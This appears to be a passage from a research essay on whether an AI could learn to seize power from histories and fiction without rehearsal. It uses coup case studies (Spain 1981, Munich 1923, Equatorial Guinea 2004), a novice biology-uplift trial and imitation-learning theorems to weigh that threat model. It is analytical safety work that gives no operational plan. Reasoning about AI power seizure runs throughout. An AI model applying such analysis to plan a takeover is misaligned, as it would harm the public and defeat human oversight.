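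Accounts of Spain's 1981 coup attempt disagree about the king's part in it and why it failed, which affects what anyone could learn from it. They also differ on details that hardly matter, such as the number of guards. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono put it at 200, while Horowitz, in *España desclasifica los archivos del golpe de Estado fallido de 1981* (2026), gives more than 150 and adds that Tejero told investigators he had arranged transport for 288.

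The plotters claimed to be acting with the king's support, and Tejero's wife and daughter repeated the claim in telephone calls that the Civil Guard intercepted on the day of the coup. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) points out that nobody has proved it. The papers that Spain released in February 2026 mostly support the king. In one recorded call, he told Milans del Bosch that no coup could hide behind the king because it would be against him, and ordered Milans to withdraw his units. The record still has gaps. By the king's own account, he told Armada not to go to parliament in his name, but Ara found no record of any meetings between the two men around that time.

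According to the official version, the coup failed because the king opposed it and his commanders obeyed him. Muñoz Bolaños argues instead that the army's senior generals were divided, and that those who wanted to join held back to avoid a confrontation with their colleagues. His main example is the commander in Zaragoza, who, he says, wanted to support the plotters but could not get his fellow generals to agree. His account fits Singh's theory well. In a note among the released papers, the plotters blamed the failure on leaving the king free and treating him "as if he were a gentleman".

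All three explanations fit the public facts, but each leads to a different lesson. If the king's authority stopped the plot, the result depended on one man whom the army would obey. If the generals' doubts about one another stopped it, it might have failed under another king too. If the plotters' mistake stopped it, the plan might have worked with one change. Losing conspirators have a reason to prefer the last explanation, since it implies that their plan was nearly right.

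Hindsight makes it harder to judge why an event turned out as it did. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group judged the ending it was given to have been more likely all along, and picked out facts that pointed towards it. Someone who knows that the Spanish coup collapsed within a day will notice its disorganisation, but would probably have called the same behaviour daring if the coup had succeeded.

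Participants' accounts also change over time. Muñoz Bolaños quotes a book of interviews in which the king said he had had no reason to doubt the regional commanders' loyalty. In his recent memoirs, according to Ara, the king wrote that half of them favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. Both statements can be true if loyalty means only that the commanders obeyed him. But readers would picture a reliable army from the first and a coup that came close to succeeding from the second.

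The missing documents include the ones that could settle these questions. *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero* (BOE, 2026), an order in Spain's state gazette, declassified everything on the 1981 coup covered by several earlier secrecy decisions. The government published 153 documents, though *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights* (de las Heras, 2026) puts the number at 167. They contain transcripts but no audio, and the full Supreme Court trial file remains closed because the government controls only its own archives. Officials described the release as everything found in the ministries, but Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono also report a government statement that it was about a quarter of the documents located so far. Ara found almost nothing in the release on the earlier civilian and military plotting, and no transcripts of the king's conversations with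 the eleven regional commanders.

Some of the people who kept the records also had something to hide. According to Ara's *Six agents of the Spanish secret services were involved*, an internal report by the Spanish intelligence service found that six of its members either knew of the coup beforehand or planned operational support for it. Catalan News adds that some took part in the cover-up afterwards. Courts convicted only one of the six, so anyone who relied on the trial's outcome alone would have underestimated the service's involvement for more than forty years.

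Spain still has not replaced its 1968 secrecy law. Solé Altimira reported in *Las desclasificaciones a la carta del Gobierno* (September 2026) that the government was releasing files only occasionally or under pressure from a Catalan party. It had published papers on the 1981 coup attempt, known as 23-F, but not on the surveillance of the Catalan independence movement. Officials thus choose which events historians can study through internal records, which is another kind of selection bias.

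After the 2026 release, the historian Julián Casanova told Horowitz that nobody could say anymore that we don't know what happened on 23-F. That is reasonable for the sequence of events, but much less so for the preparations and the reasons for each commander's choice, which a learner would most want to know.

### Facts learned from stories

Fiction can also be mistaken for part of the record. In 2014, on the anniversary of the 23-F coup, the Spanish channel La Sexta broadcast an invented story that was presented at first as an investigative documentary about the coup. According to Qué!'s *'Operación Palace', el falso documental de Évole sobre el 23-F* (2026), it is still the channel's most-watched broadcast outside sport. The programme revealed the hoax at the end, so someone who sees a clip or reads a summary without the ending might not learn that the story was invented.

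People reason from fiction even though most of it is openly invented. Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) criticises people who begin a discussion of AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argues that they treat the film as a past case from which to generalise, even though they may know it is fiction.

Yudkowsky also points out that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller must pick one. A plan with five steps, each 80% likely to work if the previous ones did, succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A novel can show the one run in which every step worked. The vivid details that make the sequence convincing also add conditions that would have to hold in reality.

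The demands of plot produce more specific errors. In many heist films, a plan that the characters explain beforehand goes wrong, while a plan the audience hasn't heard succeeds. Anyone who took these films as data would find that explaining a plan to one's partners predicts failure, but the pattern comes from the writers' need to create suspense.

In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested whether readers absorb false information from stories. They had people read short stories whose characters made correct and incorrect claims about the world, and later gave them a general-knowledge test. Readers who had seen an incorrect claim were more likely to give it as an answer, and often believed they had known it before the experiment. Correct claims improved their answers, so the same habit of learning from fiction produced both the gains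 and the errors.

In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning readers about mistakes in the stories did not reduce their reliance on them. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. These experiments tested people's memory for isolated facts, and a language model doesn't read or remember as a person does. A model also sees the correct capital of a country in thousands of reference works, which should outweigh a mistake in a novel, but there are no factual accounts of an AI takeover to outweigh the invented ones.

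### What wider reading can correct

A model reads far more than any historian, and comparing many conflicting accounts can remove some of these errors. Witnesses have different motives, and their disagreements can be informative. If the plotters' complaint about leaving the king free is genuine, it counts against their public claim that he was behind the coup, because the complaint's writer saw him as an obstacle. Foreign archives can also help. In 2012, while Spain's own files were still secret, Germany released a record of a conversation about the coup that its ambassador had with the king a month after the event.

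Wider reading helps most when the accounts make independent mistakes. Suppose that each account estimates some quantity with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two accounts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n accounts then has an error of variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as n grows. If ρ is 0.25, the variance can never fall below a quarter of σ², so a hundred accounts are slightly less reliable than four independent ones. Accounts of coups are often far from independent. Compilers of coup lists borrow cases from one another. Muñoz Bolaños says academic historians left most of the explaining of 23-F to journalists and novelists, and a story that several books repeat may go back to a single participant.

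A reader can also correct a known selection bias. If one failure in ten leaves a record, each recorded failure should count ten times. But someone has to find that rate first, and more accounts of recorded cases will not reveal it. To estimate such a rate, Dyck and his co-authors needed a sudden change in scrutiny that affected some companies more than others. Once they published their estimate, anyone could learn it by reading. For abandoned coup plots, a comparable opportunity might come when a regime collapses and its police files open, though plots the police never discovered would still be missing.

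Reading more cannot recover what nobody wrote down. The eleven Spanish commanders spoke with the king on a night when some were deciding whether to rebel, and the released files contain no transcripts of those conversations. Further reading may turn up the same recollections or objections to them. Historians would need recordings or notes from that night, if any survive, to find out whether the commanders were obeying the king or were unsure of one another.

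## Have people learned to seize power from books and films?

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli advises rulers to prepare for war in peacetime by drilling their soldiers, hunting to toughen themselves and learn the terrain, and reading histories. He tells them to study why past commanders won or lost and to choose a famous predecessor to imitate. He writes that Alexander imitated Achilles, Caesar imitated Alexander, and the Roman general Scipio imitated Cyrus, founder of the Persian Empire, as the Greek writer Xenophon had described him.

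Achilles is a figure of legend, and Xenophon's Cyrus is largely invented. Cyrus may still have been a good model. Machiavelli says that Scipio resembled him in chastity, friendliness, humanity and generosity, which an invented character can display as well as a real one. However, the story that Scipio imitated Cyrus may be mistaken. Cicero wrote that Scipio Africanus always had Xenophon in his hands, but two generals had that name. Machiavelli seems to mean the elder, who defeated Hannibal, while historians usually take Cicero to mean the younger.

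Machiavelli also praises talking through imagined battles, a kind of preparation between reading about war and fighting in one. The Greek general Philopoemen would stop on country walks and ask his friends what they should do if an enemy held a nearby hill, or how they could retreat from where they stood. Machiavelli claims that after these discussions nothing in war could surprise Philopoemen, but his enemies captured him in a skirmish in 183 BC and put him to death.

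### Guicciardini's objection

Machiavelli's friend Francesco Guicciardini, who governed several territories for the popes, distrusted historical examples. In his *Ricordi*, a collection of private maxims, he warns that judging by examples is very misleading unless they match the present case in every respect, because the smallest difference can change the result enormously. People who constantly cite the Romans, he says, would need a city like Rome to follow the Roman example, and expecting it of a different city is like expecting a donkey to run like a horse.

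Guicciardini still thought people could learn from history, although his warning, taken literally, would rule that out, since no two cases match completely. He believed that past events recur under new names and that someone with a good eye can recognise them. Four maxims after the warning, he uses a Roman example himself. He advises against starting a revolt in the hope of popular support, because Brutus and Cassius expected it after killing Caesar and instead had to take refuge from the people.

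Guicciardini's more defensible claim is that a reader can't tell from an example which differences matter. In another maxim, in Ohebsion's loose English version (*Francesco Guicciardini Quotes*), he says that books do not contain the exceptions to general rules and people have to learn them through discretion.

Small differences can decide whether people join a revolt. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each of 100 people in a square will riot once enough others are rioting. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one rioter, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the second person is replaced by someone who needs two rioters, the first person riots alone, because nobody else will join a single rioter.

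The two crowds are almost identical, but a historian would describe a popular uprising in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. If officers choose sides by watching one another, as Singh's research on coups suggests, a plotter could copy a successful coup closely and still fail because of one officer. Granovetter's crowd is unusually fragile, though. If ten people had been willing to start, replacing one person would have changed little.

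Guicciardini criticised Machiavelli in a commentary on the *Discourses*, written in 1530, after Machiavelli's death. *Guicciardini Refutes Machiavelli* (2013), an essay on the international relations blog IR Folks from Times Past, quotes his complaint that Machiavelli was too fond of violent methods and his warning that rulers should not treat Machiavelli's advice as an absolute rule. Guicciardini also defends the old saying that money is the sinews of war, which Machiavelli had rejected. War, he writes, demands "a flood of money impossible to imagine without personal experience". On his view, someone who had read what a campaign cost but had never paid for one would still be unprepared for the expense.

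Machiavelli had practical experience too, from fourteen years as a Florentine official and diplomat. Both men thought few plots succeed. They disagreed mainly about how far a general rule could guide someone in a new case.

### When an example proves something

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz explained in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, which uses of an example require it to be true. An invented example can explain an idea or show how it works out in particular circumstances, though Clausewitz preferred real ones because they are closer to practical life. One undisputed fact is enough to prove that something is possible, but to prove a general rule from a case, a writer must trace in detail how its circumstances produced the result.

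By this standard, a novel about a coup can teach a reader what plotters might try, but not whether it would work. Many histories also fall short. Clausewitz complained that writers touch on three or four battles to make their evidence look strong, when one case analysed thoroughly would teach more than ten treated superficially. If someone lists a dozen defeats in which the losing army attacked in separate converging columns, an opponent can list a dozen victories won the same way.

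The modern lists of coups partly address this complaint because they include failures. A researcher can use them to check whether a condition usually accompanies success, but they don't show how the condition had its effect, as Clausewitz wanted readers to see.

He also preferred recent wars, because older records had lost their detail and weapons had changed. He thought anyone who wanted to teach war entirely through historical examples would first need long personal experience of war.

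### Plotters and their models

An account of a power grab can inspire another attempt, suggest a plan, or help plotters carry one out more skillfully. Inspiration is the easiest to document, because plotters like to compare themselves with famous predecessors. It is much harder to show that an account supplied the plan or the skill.

Benito Mussolini became prime minister of Italy in October 1922, as his Fascist squads marched on Rome. Within days, a Nazi speaker told a Munich audience that Germany had its own Mussolini, Adolf Hitler. In November 1923 Hitler tried to start a march on Berlin from a Munich beer hall. He forced Bavaria's leading officials at gunpoint to promise their support, but they withdrew it once they were free. The next day police fired on his marchers, about twenty people died, and Hitler later went to prison.

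There is good evidence that Mussolini inspired Hitler's attempt to seize power. His influence on the plan is likely but harder to isolate, because Hitler also had Kemal Atatürk's rise in Turkey in mind. The historian Stefan Ihrig argues in *Atatürk in the Nazi Imagination* (2014) that the Turkish example was very important to the early Nazis.

Hitler may also have copied the wrong part of Mussolini's rise to power, the march on Rome. Mussolini's squads had few weapons, and the Italian army could probably have dispersed them. But the king refused to sign a decree of martial law and offered Mussolini the government, and most of the marchers entered Rome only afterwards. Newspaper readers in Munich could learn about the march more easily than about the king's reasons. Hitler did look for allies in office, but they consented only while he held them at gunpoint. Germany's president appointed him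 chancellor in 1933, and by then he had his own failed coup to learn from as well as Mussolini's success.

The Bolsheviks in Russia are a successful case. Vladimir Lenin made notes on Clausewitz during the First World War, and in September 1917 he urged his party's leaders to treat insurrection as an art, an idea he took from Karl Marx. The Bolsheviks seized Petrograd, then the capital, the following month. But many of them also had practice from the failed revolution of 1905, when Leon Trotsky, who directed much of the 1917 seizure, had helped to lead the city's council of workers. Lenin later called 1905 a "dress rehearsal" without which the victory of 1917 would have been impossible. Nobody can test that claim, but Lenin had read a great deal about revolution and still thought that practice had been indispensable.

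A plotter's reported ownership of a book is weaker evidence that he learned from it. General Mohamed Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister, reportedly owned Luttwak's coup handbook. The government blamed Oufkir when air force jets fired on King Hassan II's airliner in August 1972. The king landed safely, and Oufkir died within hours, officially by suicide. Even if he had read the handbook closely, he could also have learned from his years running the country's security forces and from helping to suppress a different coup attempt in 1971.

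Ownership means little without a comparison, because many officers who never plotted must also have bought such a popular book. Suppose 30% of plotters and 25% of comparable officers owned it (both figures are invented). Finding a copy would then raise the odds that its owner was a plotter by only a fifth, and it wouldn't show whether the book had improved the plot.

New York prosecutors made a similar argument about *The Battle of Algiers* (1966), a film that re-enacts an Algerian rebel campaign against French rule. They showed it to the jury at the trial of a group of Black Panthers accused of planning bombings, to suggest that the group had used it as a guide. In 1971 the jury acquitted the defendants of every charge.

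The real plot that most closely resembles a story was a 2004 attempt to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. Mercenaries with mainly British backers set out to replace the president of the oil-rich country with an exiled politician. In Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Dogs of War* (1974), a British industrialist hires mercenaries to overthrow the government of a small African country with valuable minerals. Much of the book describes their preparations.

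Forsyth's novel may have inspired the plotters, but the resemblance does not prove it. Their leader, Simon Mann, had served in Britain's special forces and worked for private military companies in Africa, so he did not need the novel to learn how to hire soldiers. The novel may also be partly based on real events, since press reports have linked Forsyth's research to a plot against the same country in the early 1970s.

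The fictional attack succeeds, but most of the real attackers never reached Equatorial Guinea. In March 2004 Zimbabwean police arrested Mann at Harare airport, where he was waiting for weapons, and impounded a plane carrying 64 former soldiers. Two days later, Equatorial Guinea's authorities arrested fifteen suspected members of an advance party. Mann spent more than five years in prison.

The plot had been leaking for months. Johann Smith, a South African security analyst, said he heard about it from two former soldiers the plotters had recruited. He warned British and American contacts in December 2003 and again in January. By the end of January, British officials had information that the attack was planned for mid-March. Smith had also noticed that the group had hired two fishing trawlers, although only one of its members had any experience of fishing or the sea. Unlike a novelist, who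 decides which characters keep a secret, Mann had to rely on everyone he approached.

### Militants with manuals

In *Beyond the Internet* and *"Dumb" Yet Deadly*, both published in 2010, the political scientist Michael Kenney examined what Islamist militants, particularly in Britain and Spain, had and had not learned from the many manuals and websites available to them.

Kenney distinguishes *techne*, general technical knowledge that a manual can set out, from *mētis*, the practical skill that people develop by doing something repeatedly under local conditions. *Mētis* is close to tacit knowledge. Many militants had access to the technical knowledge but lacked the practical skill, and they made elementary mistakes in carrying out attacks and keeping them secret. Educated militants made them too. In June 2007, a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London, and neither exploded.

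Clumsy militants can still kill, as Kenney's second title suggests. The Madrid train bombers killed more than 190 people in 2004. The two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 seem to have relied largely on published instructions, and killed three. So reading can be enough for some simple acts of destruction. A coup is harder because the plotters need other people to obey them afterwards.

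Kenney's evidence also has a selection problem, because police and courts know most about militants who made mistakes, and the more skilful ones may be missing. To find out how much the lack of practice mattered, a researcher would have to compare militants who had trained with similar ones who had only read.

### Learning from one's own results and other people's

Researchers can compare these kinds of experience more precisely in work where people record every attempt. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, analysed more than 6,500 heart operations that 71 surgeons performed with a new technology over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from those surgeons' successes.

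A plausible explanation from psychology is that people tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, so they have less reason to look for their own mistakes. When someone else fails, they more readily blame that person. This suggests that studying someone else's failed coup has an advantage over attempting one, because the reader has no reputation to protect, while the plotter may prefer to blame bad luck.

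By contrast, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and retained the lessons of failure for longer. This may be because a lost rocket usually leads to a formal inquiry, whereas a surgeon may be able to attribute a bad result to the patient's condition.

A reader of histories could overlook the risks in a coup that nearly failed because it succeeded in the end, and NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. In October 2002, foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and flights continued. Three months later, foam struck Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA then grounded the fleet and investigated. The damage to Atlantis had provided much of the same warning,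 but the mission's success made the warning easy to neglect.

However, neither study shows that other people's experience can replace practice, because all the surgeons were already operating and all the organisations were already launching rockets. They could try what they learned from others in their next attempt, and their own experience helped them understand what had gone wrong.

### Beginners in a laboratory

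A randomised trial comes closer to testing what written advice can do for beginners. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

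The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with leading models from three companies, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Both percentages count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

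The models may still have helped with parts of the work. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps. They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

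Some of the difficulty came from the language models' bad advice, which often included wrong genetic sequences or the wrong materials. People using the models first requested materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Perhaps watching someone's hands teaches part of a skill that written instructions leave out, although the trial did not test this. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

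Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study read, and both could attempt the tasks as often as they liked, so the study did not compare reading with practice. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, so even reading combined with up to 156 hours in a laboratory was seldom enough without a teacher. This result is more relevant to the no-rehearsal argument than the small difference between the groups.

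The trial has other limits as a guide to power grabs. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. The participants were beginners, who may not have known what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Laboratory work depends on manual skill, while much of a plot involves persuading people. The models only advised people, so the results do not show how well a model would act on its own.

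### What reading gave them

Reading gave some of these people an ambition, a person to imitate or the outline of a plan. It also gave surgeons and engineers useful warnings, but they already had the skill to act on them. None of the cases shows a beginner learning from books or films alone how to take power.

The plotters in Munich and Equatorial Guinea had some experience but still failed. Hitler needed to know whether Bavaria's officials would keep a promise they had made at gunpoint, and Mann needed to know which of his recruits would talk. Neither man could have learned this from a history or a novel, because it depended on what particular people would do in the following days and weeks.

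## What does learning theory say about learning to act from other people's records?

Most of the plotters in the historical cases had both read and practised, so nobody can tell how much they learned from each. Researchers who train machines can separate the two, because they control what the learner sees. In imitation learning, a learner copies recorded actions without trying any itself and seeing the results.

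A record of someone driving might pair each camera image with what the driver did at that moment. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, a training program adjusts a model until it predicts the driver's actions from the images. The model then drives by taking the actions it predicts. Researchers call the recorded actor the expert, even if that actor performs badly, and call a rule for choosing actions a policy.

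Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Results about copying drivers and robots therefore also apply to pretraining if their other assumptions hold.

### How one mistake leads to others

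A learner's actions affect what it faces next. If a model learning to drive from a good driver's records drifts slightly towards the kerb, its camera shows a view that rarely appears in those records. The model has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert met, the learner departs from the expert's choice on an average share ε of the steps. Then

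learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100, the largest possible loss over 100 steps. So a learner that is right 99% of the time in the recorded situations might still fail at every step. For example, a learner might always get the first step wrong but get the other 99 right when placed in the expert's position. Its average error, ε, would be exactly 0.01. But if that first mistake takes it somewhere the records never covered, and it never gets back, it fails at all 100 steps.

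The same error rate leads to far fewer bad steps under other assumptions. The table shows the expected number out of 100 steps if the expert makes none.

| Where the mistakes fall and what follows | Expected bad steps |
|---|---|
| Always at the first step, with no recovery | 100 |
| A 1% chance at each step, with no recovery | About 37 |
| A 1% chance at each step, and a second mistake happens to undo the first | About 29 |
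| A 1% chance at each step, with no effect on later steps | 1 |

The third figure comes from a formula for a sequence-prediction problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The bound of 100 has to hold for every possible task, including those where one slip ruins everything, so it doesn't predict what will happen in a particular task such as driving, where a driver can usually steer back to the middle of the lane after a slip.

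Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The training program adds those answers to the records, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, the extra cost is about 1 if u is 1, and about 5 if u is 5.

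If even the expert cannot repair the damage from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. Some mistakes in a coup are like this. If a recruit goes to the police in the first week, an experienced plotter may be no more able to save the plan than a beginner. Corrected practice could make such mistakes rarer but not less damaging. A reader of histories gets no corrections, because the people in the histories cannot comment on the reader's moves.

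Developers of language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, face the same problem. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) notes that an agent chooses each action from its whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, so unfamiliar material can build up in that history as well as in the outside world. The researchers had a model begin a programming task and an expert take over partway through, which gave them examples of how to continue from the model's own mistakes. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) returns to the older DAgger method for the same reason.

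### When copying is enough

For years, researchers took the T² result to mean that copying from fixed records was inherently worse than learning with corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often wrong. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that

learner's shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns than the expert. The formula does not include T. R is the range of total reward, N is the number of policies the learner could choose from, n is the number of complete records, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

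The proof measures error by whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from the expert's choice, the two face the same situations, so the chance that a run contains any departure is the same whichever of them is acting. The learner can lose at most R in a run that contains a departure. When the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard measure of error in pretraining, the chance of a departure falls as the number of records grows.

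With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140/n. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the learner would need about 1,400 complete records, regardless of the number of steps in the task. There are only hundreds of recorded coup attempts, by many different plotters, and a large neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

The result also depends on several conditions:

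- The expert's policy must be one that the learner can represent.
- The range of total reward must not grow with the length of the task. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the guaranteed shortfall grows in proportion to length.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The records must be independent, complete runs by the same expert in the environment that the learner will face.

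If the expert's choices vary at random, a similar guarantee holds, but it improves more slowly. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth can then take a hundred times as many records.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, models trained to imitate a simulated walker or an Atari player did no worse as the tasks grew longer. Models trained to imitate an expert model that closed brackets in the right order did get worse, apparently because longer strings made the expert's policy harder to represent.

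Later work has examined what happens when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that next-token prediction can then multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, every training objective that adds up errors token by token has this problem. A method that compares whole sequences avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) finds that, under the error measure that matches the usual training objective, this factor does not grow with length.

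Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the condition on language models. They used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert at arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then trained another copy of the base model on the expert's answers. The copy performed as well as the expert, and feedback from the expert on the copy's own answers did not improve it further. But when they trained a small model on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's answers to school mathematics problems, it did much worse than DeepSeek, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Such answers may be too compressed for a weaker model to imitate, or may rely on reasoning it cannot represent.

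*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can compound exponentially with the number of steps when actions vary continuously, as a robot's steering angle does. With discrete tokens, errors grow at most polynomially, for example with the square of the number of steps. The paper also finds that copying avoids compounding errors if the expert's records cover a wide enough range of situations. By that reasoning, accounts of failed plots could be useful because they show situations that follow a mistake, although behaviour cloning would also copy how the losers responded.

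These theorems compare the learner with the expert, the person whose actions were recorded, and don't require the expert to be skilled. Since about half of recorded coup attempts fail, a perfect copy of the average plotter would fail about half the time, even in the same circumstances. To do better, a learner would have to work out which actions caused the successes.

### Causes that the record leaves out

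A record shows what someone did but may not show why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking so well in the recordings. When it has to drive, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, so it drives worse than the model with less information.

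In one driving simulation, a model's good predictions of what the expert did next concealed a bad policy. The model received the car's past positions and predicted recorded driving better than a model without them, but it averaged about 6.5 collisions in tests, compared with 3.4 for the other.

De Haan and colleagues solve the problem by letting the learner interact with the expert or the environment. If each of 20 features might or might not influence the expert, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. The learner can narrow these down by asking the expert what to do in selected situations, or by trying policies based on different combinations and comparing their rewards, but neither method is possible with the recordings alone.

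Copying an expert can also go wrong when the expert knew something that the record omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, but the records show only the choice and the result. A copier that doesn't know where the prize is can only pick at random. Every opened box in the records contained a prize, so if the copier treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty, even though the true chance is one half.

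More records of the same kind would not help, because the expert never opens the wrong box. The copier has to treat its own choice as an intervention, an action that carries no information about where the prize is. To do that, it must know that something hidden guided the expert.

The same problem could arise if the boxes were two garrisons, one of which had secretly promised to support a coup. A history might report only that the plotters went to one garrison and its soldiers joined them. A reader could conclude that soldiers join when plotters arrive, although the plotters chose that garrison because of its promise. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when observations reveal the hidden fact. A reader who learned of the promise from a memoir would understand why the soldiers joined, but would still need to find out which garrison, if any, had made a promise in a new case.

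### Learning how to find out

A learner might instead pick up a method for discovering such facts. The strongest evidence that records can teach this comes from *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), in which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments and then carry out successful new ones.

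In the simplest test, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a pattern that changes in every episode. The agent first has five steps to set variables and watch how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and must choose what to change. During training, the agent only copied an expert that tested each variable in turn and then acted on the results.

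The researchers removed from the training records every pattern in which D influenced E, even indirectly, and then tested the agent on patterns where D was the main influence on E. The agent earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the best policy more closely than simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever earlier action had given the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the only five that mattered, and the agent learned to test exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

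This works only if the records show an expert's experiments and their results, and the agent can run its own experiments in the new case. A follow-up test confirmed that watching the variables without changing them was not enough. The agents had an unlimited supply of new demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that they could learn the method from a few hundred.

In a harder task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and agents had to discover which feature earned a reward. They learned this much more readily when they also had to predict short explanations, such as that an object was correct because of its shape. In a related test, the correct object stood out in all three ways, so the agents could not tell from the records which feature mattered. Agents trained on explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.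 Similarly, several explanations fit the public facts of Spain's 1981 coup attempt, and a model might learn whichever one its sources repeated most, even if it was false.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with only pretraining. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could handle a new case where a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well for the two familiar features, so the test shows what the model could do with well-chosen examples.

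These results weaken premise 4 of the no-rehearsal argument, that nothing makes up for a lack of practice. A system might learn from records how to investigate an unfamiliar situation, then gather the missing facts during the attempt. However, the agent could test every variable without penalty, whereas an officer may report a plotter who sounds them out. The researchers also used small networks with no loops, but officers who choose sides by watching one another form a loop. The researchers caution that active learning can still be much more effective than passive learning.

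### How stories differ from demonstrations

The theorems assume that the learner sees each situation and the action taken in it, but a history may cover hundreds of decisions in one sentence, such as "the rebels took the radio station". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, observes that demonstrations can capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. A written summary usually loses such detail. A reader who wanted to copy the rebels would have to work out the missing decisions.

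A language model also often copies the actions of the writer rather than those of the person seizing power. In a history of a coup, the next token is the historian's next word, so the historian is the expert that the model imitates. Even if every condition of the theorems held, they would guarantee only that the model writes about coups as historians do. The exception is writing that is itself part of seizing power, such as a manipulative letter, because its writer is the person taking the action.

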